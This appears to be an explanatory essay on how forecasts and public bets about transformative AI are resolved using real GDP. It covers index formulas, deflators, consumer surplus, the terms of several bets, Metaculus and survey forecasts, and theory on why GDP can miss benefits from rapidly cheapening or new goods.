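# Which quantities can settle forecasts about transformative AI when GDP misleads

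## Real GDP, consumer surplus and what makes a forecast resolvable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers and grant-makers have spent years forecasting when it will arrive, and some people have bet money on it. Any such forecast needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding from observations whether the forecast came true. Most criteria in use rely on real GDP, the value of what a country produces, adjusted for price changes. But real GDP might rise only modestly even if AI transformed daily life, because prices collapsed, most of the benefit went to users who paid little, or new goods changed what people spend money on. Judging whether another quantity would work better requires knowing how statisticians calculate GDP and what makes a quantity suitable for settling a forecast.

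### What GDP counts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, defines GDP in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) adds that the goods and services must be final. A buyer consumes a final good or keeps it as a lasting asset, whereas an intermediate good is used up in making another product. If a baker buys flour for $1 and sells the bread for $3, GDP rises by $3, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour. Likewise, a chatbot subscription is a final purchase when a household pays for it. When a law firm pays for it month by month, the subscription is an input to legal services and counts toward GDP only through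 what the firm's clients pay.

GDP leaves out much of what people don't pay for, but not all of it. BEA excludes unpaid housework, do-it-yourself projects and unpaid care of family members. But it counts the rent that homeowners could have charged a tenant, and it values free checking accounts using the gap between the interest a bank pays its depositors and the interest they could have earned on safe government securities.

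### From spending to quantities

Nominal GDP adds up spending at the prices of the day. Real GDP is an attempt to strip out price changes and leave the quantities, which is easy for one good and awkward for two. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) has a small example with fruit:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
| Total spending | $5.00 | $9.00 |

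Spending rose by 80%. How much more fruit is there? Apples doubled and oranges fell by a third, so the answer depends on how many oranges an apple is worth. Write p for a price, q for a quantity, a subscript for the year, and Σ for the sum over both fruits. A Laspeyres index values both years' fruit at the old prices, a Paasche index values both at the new prices, and a Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

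Laspeyres = Σp₁q₂ ÷ Σp₁q₁ = $6.00 ÷ $5.00 = 1.200

Paasche = Σp₂q₂ ÷ Σp₂q₁ = $9.00 ÷ $8.50 = 1.059

Fisher = √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127

Growth is therefore 20%, 6% or 13%, depending on the prices used, even though the quantities are the same in each calculation. An apple cost as much as two oranges in year 1 but only a quarter more than one orange in year 2, so the doubling of apples adds more to growth at year 1 prices.

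Before 1996, BEA used Laspeyres indices with prices from a single base year. It moved the base year about every five years, which changed the growth rates of past decades each time. Fixed weights tend to overstate growth after the base year because buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper, while the index still values those purchases at base-year prices. Since 1996, BEA has calculated a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplied the results together, which is called chain-weighting. Other countries' methods may differ slightly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) prefers Fisher indices but accepts chained Laspeyres ones, so a figure for world output can mix methods.

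In practice, BEA seldom has direct counts of quantities, so it divides spending by a price index, called the deflator. If a component of GDP is $14 and its price index is 112 (with the reference year at 100), its real value is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. An error in the index therefore causes an error in the real value. Suppose spending on a service halves. Measured real output rises fivefold if the index shows a 90% fall in price, but stays flat if it shows a 50% fall. The measured output of a technology that is quickly getting cheaper and better therefore depends heavily on the deflator.

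### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. On a graph with quantity along the bottom and price up the side, a demand curve shows the most that a buyer would pay for each successive unit. Consumer surplus is the area under that curve and above the price. If D(q) is the height of the curve at quantity q, and buyers take Q units at price P, then

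consumer surplus = ∫₀^Q (D(q) − P) dq

and household spending is the rectangle below it, P × Q.

If a map service costs $5 a month and five people would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for it, the first three subscribe. They spend $15 between them and gain a consumer surplus of $5 + $3 + $1 = $9. If the provider then makes the service free, all five use it, household spending on maps drops to zero, and consumer surplus rises to $30, the total they would have been willing to pay.

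A service that has been free from the start enters every sum in the index formulas with a price of zero, so a hundred million new users would not change the Laspeyres, Paasche or Fisher figures. The service may affect other figures, since the provider employs people, buys servers and perhaps sells advertising. But those effects depend on the provider's costs and revenue, and there is no reason for them to match what users gain.

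GDP measures production rather than welfare, and market prices are a sensible way to add up production. Problems arise when a forecaster wants to predict how much users gain but specifies GDP in the contract.

### Defining transformation by growth

The best-known definitions of transformative AI all use the growth of gross world product (GWP), the GDP of the whole world. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%.

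*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year, which means a doubling in roughly 2.6 years. At that pace, according to a plain-language summary from Open Philanthropy, the electrification of Britain and America, which lasted from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Davidson gives Cotra's threshold as 20–30% a year, so a world economy growing at 25% would meet Cotra's threshold, as Davidson describes it, but not Davidson's own.

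Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes a version of Cotra's definition in which the software must cause the tenfold acceleration on the assumption that people use it wherever it would be profitable. This version concerns what AI could do to growth, so AI could meet it while measured growth stayed at 3% if regulation or habit slowed adoption. No statistical office publishes the growth that would have occurred under full adoption, and a bet settled by published GWP therefore tests a related but different concept from Cotra's.

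The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion for the speed of "takeoff", the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that dominates the economy. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one. The criterion needs no date because it concerns the order of two events. It can still mislead because, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could develop gradually and yet have little effect on total output until just before it overtakes everything else.

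Suppose ordinary output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 0.1 and grows fivefold every year. Total output rises from 100.1 in year 0 to 175 in year 4, which is less than a doubling. In year 5 it reaches 428, so the one-year doubling comes first. The criterion therefore gives the result "fast", even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

### What a resolution criterion has to fix

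*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, uses a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who read the question should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will AI transform the American economy by 2035?" fails this test. "Will US GDP grow by 30% in 2035?" looks much better, but it still doesn't specify most of what is needed to resolve it.

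| Part | What the writer must settle | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Real or nominal, total or per person, annual or quarterly | Annual real GDP |
| Source | Who publishes the deciding figure | BEA |
| Threshold | The number and its units | At least 30% above the 2034 level |
| Date | The period covered and the day of resolution | Calendar 2035, resolved in April 2036 |
| Revisions | Which vintage of the figure counts | BEA's "early annual" estimate, due at the end of March 2036 |
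| Fallback | What happens if the source ends or changes | A successor agency's figure; failing that, the IMF's; failing that, the bet is void |

Quarterly growth can mislead because BEA states it at an annual rate, the rate that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. A 5% rise in one quarter is reported as 21.6%, and a rise of less than 7% is enough to pass 30%. US growth passed 30% on this measure in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic shutdowns. A question about "30% growth" that didn't name the period could have resolved yes on a partial recovery from a recession.

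Loose terms cause disputes even when the stakes and the subject are small. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 the parties needed an arbiter to decide who had won, because nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". Tight wording can go wrong too. The same report describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved no because the US Department of Defense never gave the confirmation that the rules required.

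### Five tests for a candidate quantity

The missile question had a clear rule but resolved to the wrong answer, so a resolution criterion needs more than clarity. The quantity it uses must also suit the purpose, which depends on the quantity's validity, range, precision, continuity, and resistance to manipulation or changes in method.

A quantity is valid if it moves when, and only when, the forecast event happens. GDP can miss a benefit, as with the free map service, and it can rise without a transformation, as in the rebound of 2020. Validity also depends on the event. Kokotajlo objects to GWP because the event to worry about is a "point of no return", after which people can do little to reduce the risk from AI, and this might come years before growth picks up. As a precedent, Kokotajlo cites European powers' rule over most of the Americas by 1700, well before world output accelerated.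 This is a strong objection to using GWP as a warning sign, but a much weaker one to using it for forecasts about the economy itself, where the open issue is whether GDP tracks the economic change.

A quantity has range if it can register a very large change. Real GDP has no upper limit, but the share of workers who use AI cannot exceed 100%, and an average score of seven on a ten-point satisfaction scale cannot double. A forecasting question can also impose a limit on a quantity that has none, so Metaculus tells question writers to leave the bounds of a numerical range open if there is even a small chance of a value outside it.

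Whether GDP is precise enough to settle a forecast depends on how large its noise and revisions are relative to the threshold. BEA (2026) reports that its estimate of quarterly real growth moved by 0.52 percentage points on average between the first release and the third, two months later, over 2000–2024. Fixler and colleagues found an average absolute revision of 1.21 points between the first release and the latest figures, for 1999–2022. Both numbers refer to annualised quarterly rates. Revisions of this size could easily change the outcome of a forecast that growth in some quarter will exceed 3%. They would hardly matter at a threshold of 30%, though revisions might well grow if the economy were changing ten times faster. Revisions also don't capture every error. As Fixler and colleagues explain, nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so BEA studies how well successive estimates agree.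 A flaw in a price index that persists through every vintage would never show up as a revision.

Continuity means that someone will still be publishing the series when the question closes. This is a concern for forecasts that run for decades. Even BEA stopped publishing non-seasonally adjusted nominal GDP in 2008, and the version it introduced in 2018 is not comparable with the old one. Headline GDP is about as likely to continue as any economic statistic, and much more likely to continue than a series that depends on one research team's grant.

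Finally, the quantity should be robust to changes of method and hard for someone with money on the outcome to manipulate. GDP is hard to manipulate because national accounts draw on surveys, tax records and administrative data from across the economy, whereas a single company can change its own list price overnight. Changes of method are a more likely problem for GDP, and they can happen without bad faith. In 2013 BEA began counting research and development spending as investment, which added to GDP an activity that firms were already carrying out. A new formula can also change the result. In the fruit example, switching from Laspeyres to Fisher lowers growth from 20% to 13% using the same data on apples and oranges.

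## Bets and forecasting questions that use GDP

At least four public bets on AI and economic growth are open, and a measure of real output can decide the winner in each. People who stand to lose money tend to argue about the wording beforehand, so the terms are good evidence of what informed opponents will accept as proof that AI has transformed the economy. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would rise by 15% within a year. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two bets on world output, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan has another bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

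| Bet | The side betting on AI wins if | Deadline | Stakes, AI side first | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or world primary energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 v. $4,000, in an index fund | 20% |
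| Barnett v. Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 v. $2,000, in an index fund | 20% |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% |

The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which the side betting on AI would neither gain nor lose money on average. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even at 20%. The break-even probability need not match any bettor's own forecast. Presumably MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower.

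### A 15% jump in US output

The parties to the newest bet agreed its terms on X over two days. According to their summary, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the deciding figure is BEA's quarterly, seasonally adjusted series for real GDP per person, code A939RX. Write y for that figure and Q for a quarter. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

y in quarter Q ≥ 1.15 × (the highest y in any quarter up to Q − 4)

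where Q − 4 is the same quarter one year earlier. While the economy keeps growing, the highest earlier figure is the one from a year before, and the formula gives ordinary annual growth.

The clause Moll posted on 15 August gives a different result after a recession. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 and then recovers to 102 within a year. It has grown about 16% in that year but is only 2% above its old peak, so the recovery doesn't count. This protects the sceptics from losing the bet because of a rebound like the one in 2020.

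The same day, MacAskill posted a clause that protects the other side of the bet by counting only humans in the population. If a statistical office began to count AI systems as people, millions of them could be added to the population, and GDP per person could fall during a boom.

A 15% jump would be far outside recent experience. *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, rose 1.8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. At 2% a year, GDP per person takes about seven years to rise by 15%, which is roughly the full length of the bet.

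Headline growth looks faster because BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 4.3% for the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second. These rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. In 2025, growth was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

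BEA had first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, and its third estimate is due on 23 December. To allow for such revisions, the bet's rules have the parties wait for BEA's third estimate of a quarter if a release shows growth of between 14.5% and 15.5% over the earlier peak. A revision of 0.9 points to one quarter's annualised rate changes the level of output by about 0.2%. That would move a reading near 15% by about a quarter of a point, well within the half-point margin on either side.

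BEA has made much larger revisions, though. It changed its estimate for the last quarter of 2008 from a 3.8% annualised fall to a 6.2% fall (Hanson 2026, *Trump calls GDP "fake"*). A revision of that size would move a reading near 15% by about 0.7 points.

Outside the margin, revisions can help only MacAskill's side. If BEA's first estimate is 15.6%, his side wins at once, even if BEA later lowers the figure to 14.9%. If the first estimate for a period in 2030 is 14%, the bet stays open, and his side would still win if a later release raised the figure to 16%. This advantage ends in early 2034, when BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033. The advantage is probably small, because an ordinary revision would matter only if growth were already close to the threshold.

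The price indices are a bigger worry. Between BEA's first and second estimates for the third quarter of 2026, growth in current-dollar GDP rose from 5.6% to 6.2%, while real growth rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. Roughly a third of the upward revision to real growth came from lower measured prices. According to Hanson, the largest revisions to business investment were in software, and came mainly from a revised Bureau of Labor Statistics price index for software publishing. Revising the price index for a single AI-related product had noticeably changed measured GDP growth.

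BEA also changes its methods. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the agency announced a new deflator for consumer spending on software, which adds producer prices for games and for hosting services to the consumer price index it had used alone. The bet's terms name a series but don't fix the method behind it, so the bet would be settled using the figures from any changed method. The parties have yet to choose a neutral arbiter, who would step in only if they disputed the result or found it ambiguous, for instance because BEA had abandoned the series.

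BEA has also come under political pressure. President Trump called the 3.4% estimate "FAKE" because BEA published it before the midterm elections and raised it afterwards, and he demanded an investigation. Hanson found that BEA had scheduled the release date by February and that the revision was far from a record. Trump had already fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, after a weak jobs report. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed BEA about its June 2026 changes to inflation methods. A bet that runs until 2034 depends on BEA staying independent, though none of this is evidence that anyone has altered the numbers.

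### What very cheap AI would do to the 2026 bet

Falling prices need not hurt MacAskill's side, provided that BEA measures them well. Imagine that AI takes over services that make up 10% of GDP. Within a year their true price, for a fixed level of quality, falls by 95%. People use ten times as much, so spending on these services halves. Nothing else in the economy changes, and the shift happens at a steady pace. Linking four quarterly Fisher indices gives the growth that BEA would report:

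| Fall in price that the index shows | Measured growth in real GDP | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the true fall) | About 20% | MacAskill's side |
| 90% | About 13% | Moll's side |
| 50% | 0% | Moll's side |

People in this economy consume exactly the same things in all three rows. But MacAskill's side wins $240,000 if the index shows a 95% fall and loses $60,000 if it shows a 90% fall, even though an index showing 90% seems reasonably accurate.

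Unpaid benefits are a bigger problem for MacAskill's side, because even a better price index may not capture them. Suppose an AI tutor is free from its first day. Families cancel their paid lessons, and statisticians record less tutoring. Unless BEA treats the free tutor as a price cut on the old lessons, the accounts record nothing to replace them. Children could be learning far more while measured output of education fell. Moll's side would then win, and fairly, since the parties agreed to bet on GDP. But it would be wrong to conclude from the result that AI had changed little.

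*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but calls the dispute "a genuine and important disagreement". That seems right about GDP, but it is less clear how much the two sides disagree about what AI will do for people.

### Bets on world output

Barnett's bet with Caplan has a threshold twice as high and covers the whole world. Under the terms Caplan published in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same 130% threshold to define explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

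A growth threshold is much harder to reach for world GDP than for one country's GDP. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, US output would have to more than double in a year for world output to grow by 30%. MacAskill could therefore win easily in a year when Barnett had no chance of winning.

Caplan's published terms don't specify a data source. Barnett specified several when he wrote a question on the same event for Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. The answer to his question, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, is yes if inflation-adjusted figures from any one of the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another "highly credible institution" pass the threshold. These bodies can weight countries differently when they add up world output, so a close result could be yes on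 one set of figures and no on another. Barnett also reserves the right to exclude figures he considers unreliable, which could lead to a dispute in the kind of chaotic year when growth might hit 30%.

What the two men disagree about is bottlenecks. Barnett argues that factories can turn out computer chips much faster than people can raise children, and that copying software is cheap, so the population of AI workers could expand very quickly and improve itself along the way. Caplan replies that shortages of resources, problems of distribution and above all politics will get in the way. How, he asks, could world output "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade? (Barnett needs 30%, not a doubling.)

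Permits are a serious obstacle to power stations and factories, but much less of one to a chatbot that teaches or diagnoses. So Caplan could be right about the bottlenecks and win the bet even if nearly free AI services that need no permit changed daily life. If the whole world went through the example above, with a tenth of the economy expanding tenfold in a year, measured growth would be only 20% even with a perfect price index, and Barnett would lose.

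Barnett also wins his bet with Sanders, at the same odds, if world primary energy consumption rises above 130% of its earlier yearly peak. Energy use doesn't depend on a deflator, so Barnett could still win this way if price indices failed during a huge build-out of data centres and factories. The energy condition wouldn't help him if the benefits came from software that grew cheaper and more efficient, because energy use might then hardly change.

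The bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* has the most unusual terms. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. He therefore wins if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. The bet counts output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky only needs him to find it plausible that output reached either limit.

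Steady growth of 7.2% a year would meet this criterion without any explosive year, because it quadruples output in 20 years. Nineteen years of 3% growth and one of 30% would raise output to only 2.3 times its starting level, so Caplan could lose to Barnett and still beat Karnofsky.

The word "conceptually" works well for falling prices because it lets Caplan correct the official figures. If official indices showed a 50% fall in the price of AI services and the evidence pointed to 95%, he could use 95%. He has also promised to count "weird" production that official statistics might leave out, such as autonomous AI systems building things in space for their own purposes.

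It is doubtful whether Caplan could count unpaid benefits. Consumer surplus lies outside the concept of GDP, so better measurement alone would not include it. A judge who took "conceptually" seriously might value the free tutor's lessons by comparing them with paid ones, but could just as reasonably refuse to. The terms don't settle this, so if most of AI's benefits were free, Karnofsky's $5,000 would depend on how Caplan interpreted "conceptually".

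### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus users forecast many of the same events without staking money. For one question, the user nostramus wrote background text that quotes the version of Cotra's definition of transformative AI that assumes people use the software wherever it is profitable. Forecasters estimate how many years will pass between the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can) and the first year in which world GDP, adjusted for inflation, is 25% above its level in every earlier year. The resolution rule omits the assumption about profitable use, so the answer depends on adoption as well as capability.

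On 30 October 2025, the median forecast from 65 forecasters for that gap was 3.4 years, presumably with AGI coming first. Another question concerns the first year in which world real GDP exceeds 130% of its earlier peak. The median from 114 forecasters was January 2055, with the middle half of the forecast running from December 2035 to 2123. Users also gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year interval before 2050.

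On the same date, 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The other 42% covers both futures in which human-level AI has little economic effect and futures in which AI transforms people's lives through services that GDP barely records, so a "no" resolution would not show which had happened.

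More recent forecasts are lower than those odds might suggest. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 7.4% for the world's real average annual growth five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4–11.6%, based on only 35 contributors. This doesn't strictly contradict the odds, since a 30% year could come more than five years after AGI. The median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, which would put the fifth year in 2035.

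Metaculus has separate questions for world GDP per person with and without "digital humans", an issue MacAskill's clause also addresses. The median forecast for five years after AGI was $25,700 counting only biological humans and $23,800 counting digital ones as well. Fewer than 20 people answered each question, so the gap shows little more than that the choice of denominator can matter.

Forecasts of a single event can also differ widely, and those for explosive growth range from 15% to 45%. In November 2025, 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance of beating Barnett, which implies a 15% chance of a year with 30% GDP growth before 2043. Yet a few weeks earlier, Metaculus' forecast for the first such year implied a 25% chance by the end of 2035 alone. Barnett's market on Manifold stood at 45% in July 2025. The three groups were small and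 different, and the one on Manifold was betting play money.

### The 2026 survey of economists and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected more careful forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted on experience and region to correct for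 this.

Participants forecast each quantity with everything taken into account, and then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
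- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

The scenarios describe capability rather than adoption, and a capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The median forecasts for average annual growth in US real GDP were:

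| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year, below the 4.1% average of 1951–73. This is far below the thresholds in the bets, partly because the researchers asked about a five-year average, which smooths out a sudden jump. Four years at 2.5% and one at 15% average 4.9%, which would look like a good five years in the table, but the same five years could win MacAskill's side its bet. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the groups' probability distributions. The 90th percentile for AI experts reached that cap, and some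 experts had forecast growth well above it.

A bet with a 20% threshold depends mostly on the upper tail, so medians are little help in judging it. In the rapid scenario, economists' median 90th-percentile forecast for 2045–49 was 7%. Someone who held that view and gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance would probably be happy to take Moll's side.

The reason economists gave most often for expecting so little growth from such capable AI was slow adoption, and they pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and limited supplies of energy and chips. These factors would reduce AI's actual effect on the economy rather than cause GDP to miss it. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from differing views of what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how fast AI would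 improve. Resolving most of that disagreement will therefore take economic data rather than better tests of AI systems, which makes the choice of data more important.

The study's forecasts for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain, follow the same pattern. Productivity grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025. Economists expected annual growth of 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, or 2.0% and 2.5% in the rapid scenario. Statisticians calculate productivity from real output, so it isn't an independent check on GDP. If a price index leads them to understate the output of AI services, they will understate productivity as well.

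Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, can be measured without a price index. It was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists' median forecast was 61% for 2030 and 58.3% for 2050. In the rapid scenario, they expected about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The researchers attribute a little over half of that scenario's decline by 2050, or some 10 million people, to AI.

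Metaculus users expect something far more drastic. In October 2026, the median forecast of 28 people was that 39.7% of the US population would be employed five years after AGI. The employment rate excludes people who are looking for work, so it is always somewhat lower than the participation rate, but in normal times the gap is smaller than 15 or 20 points. Together with the site's forecast of 7.4% world growth, this forecast describes an economy in which AI has taken over a large part of human work but no bet with a 15% or 30% threshold has paid out.

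## Economic theory: how GDP can miss rapid technological change

The Metaculus forecasts that combine mass job loss with fairly modest growth look odd, because machines that did so much of the work ought to raise output much faster. The mismatch may mean little, since few people answered those questions. But economists have found several ways that technology can advance quickly while real GDP grows slowly. In some, GDP misses gains that people enjoy, and in others GDP is accurate but the technology has delivered less than its capabilities suggest.

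### Falling prices and the weights in GDP

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) asks why US real GDP is only about six times as large as it was in 1960, rather than hundreds of times as large. His desk holds a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, and an internet connection. He guesses that any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

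Wentworth answers that statisticians value output at recent prices. In his example, an economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 per unit. Brass then becomes ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. Wentworth says transistors have become a trillion times cheaper since 1960, so at recent prices the electronics industry of 1960 was worth almost nothing, and its growth since then barely counts. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has "revolutionized" least, such as housing. He expects the GDP curve to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because something would stay scarce, if nothing else then paintings by the old masters.

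This describes an index with fixed prices, which BEA gave up in 1996. A chain-weighted index values 1985 computers at mid-1980s prices, when they were expensive, so later price falls don't erase that growth. Wentworth mentions chain-weighting in a disclaimer but thinks his conclusion still holds over long periods and large changes.

The effect of a price collapse on GDP depends on whether people keep spending on the thing that got cheaper. In a chained index, a good's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending times the growth rate of its quantity. Suppose AI services take 10% of spending and their quantity grows by 50% a year. If their share holds steady, they add 5 percentage points to growth every year. If their share halves each year, they add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and never more than 10 points in total, however much people end up using.

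Weighting by spending makes sense because people buy more of a good until one more unit is worth only what it costs, so prices reflect what each good is worth to buyers at the margin. If spending on transistors shrinks as they get cheaper, it is because another transistor is worth little to someone who already owns billions. Nobody became a trillion times better off when the price fell by a factor of a trillion. If people always spent the same fraction of their budget on each good, real GDP would track their welfare exactly, no matter how far any price fell. Wentworth's phrase "revolutionized least" is too strong, since a good with a collapsing price can dominate growth for decades if demand for it keeps up.

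Wentworth prefers GDP at 1960 prices only to show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. He admits that it wouldn't measure welfare and that nobody knows what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, rejects old prices for a different reason. He imagines that the oceans turn into orange juice. At the old price of juice, GDP would rise enormously, but in practice people near a beach would just have free orange juice. Similarly, one product that was expensive in the base year and is now nearly free could decide a bet settled at base-year prices. Someone with money on the outcome could easily manipulate the bet by mass-producing such a product, whether or not anybody wanted it.

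### String quartets

Price collapses alone don't break GDP, but new goods can. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, describe an economy that at first makes nothing but food. Output of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. The utility people get from an amount c of either good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ), with θ > 1

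where ū is a ceiling, θ controls how quickly extra units lose their value, and c̄ is a constant that makes the utility of consuming nothing equal to zero. Because θ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows. Utility therefore approaches ū but never exceeds it. There is only so much to gain from eating apples, or from hearing the same violin piece, on a given day.

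As food becomes abundant, an extra meal loses almost all its value, while quartets stay scarce, so spending moves from food to music. Once both quantities are large, the ratio of food spending to quartet spending is proportional to (food ÷ quartets)^(1−θ). With θ = 2, that ratio halves about every 18 years. Growth in real GDP is the average of 5% and 1%, weighted by spending:

| Share of spending on quartets | Growth in real GDP |
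|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 1% |

People in this economy eat just as much as they would have without the invention, and they have music as well. Without quartets, though, GDP would have kept growing by 5% a year, which multiplies it by 11.5 over fifty years. Growth of 1% a year multiplies it by only 1.6. Someone who had bet on sustained growth of at least 4% would win in the world with only food and lose in the world with music, where people are better off.

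If the quartets then disappear, people have the same food they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP doesn't return to the level it would have reached. It can only fall further, because losing the quartets counts as negative growth. Two economies with identical output can therefore have different real GDP because they reached that output by different routes, which is called path dependence.

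Path dependence is a problem for bets that compare output across decades, such as Karnofsky's with Caplan. Judging output "conceptually" lets Caplan correct a faulty price index but not path dependence, which comes from how chained real GDP is defined, not from errors in estimating it. Over a single year the path matters much less, but slow-growing new goods can still keep annual growth below a threshold.

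### Why preferences matter

Economists have known about path dependence since the 1970s. It disappears if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people split their budget across goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Trammell gives a short proof. Write x for the quantity of a good, p for its price, g for its growth rate and σ for its share of spending, with a subscript for the good. Real growth is then

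g = Σ σᵢgᵢ, where σᵢ = pᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼxⱼ

Shoppers buy until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so each p can be replaced by Uᵢ, the extra utility from one more unit of good i. With homothetic preferences, economists can choose a utility function U that doubles whenever all quantities double. A theorem of Euler's then implies that Σ Uⱼxⱼ = U, and so

g = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ ÷ U = the growth rate of U

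Real growth is then growth in utility. U depends only on what people consume now, so how they came to consume it cannot affect U.

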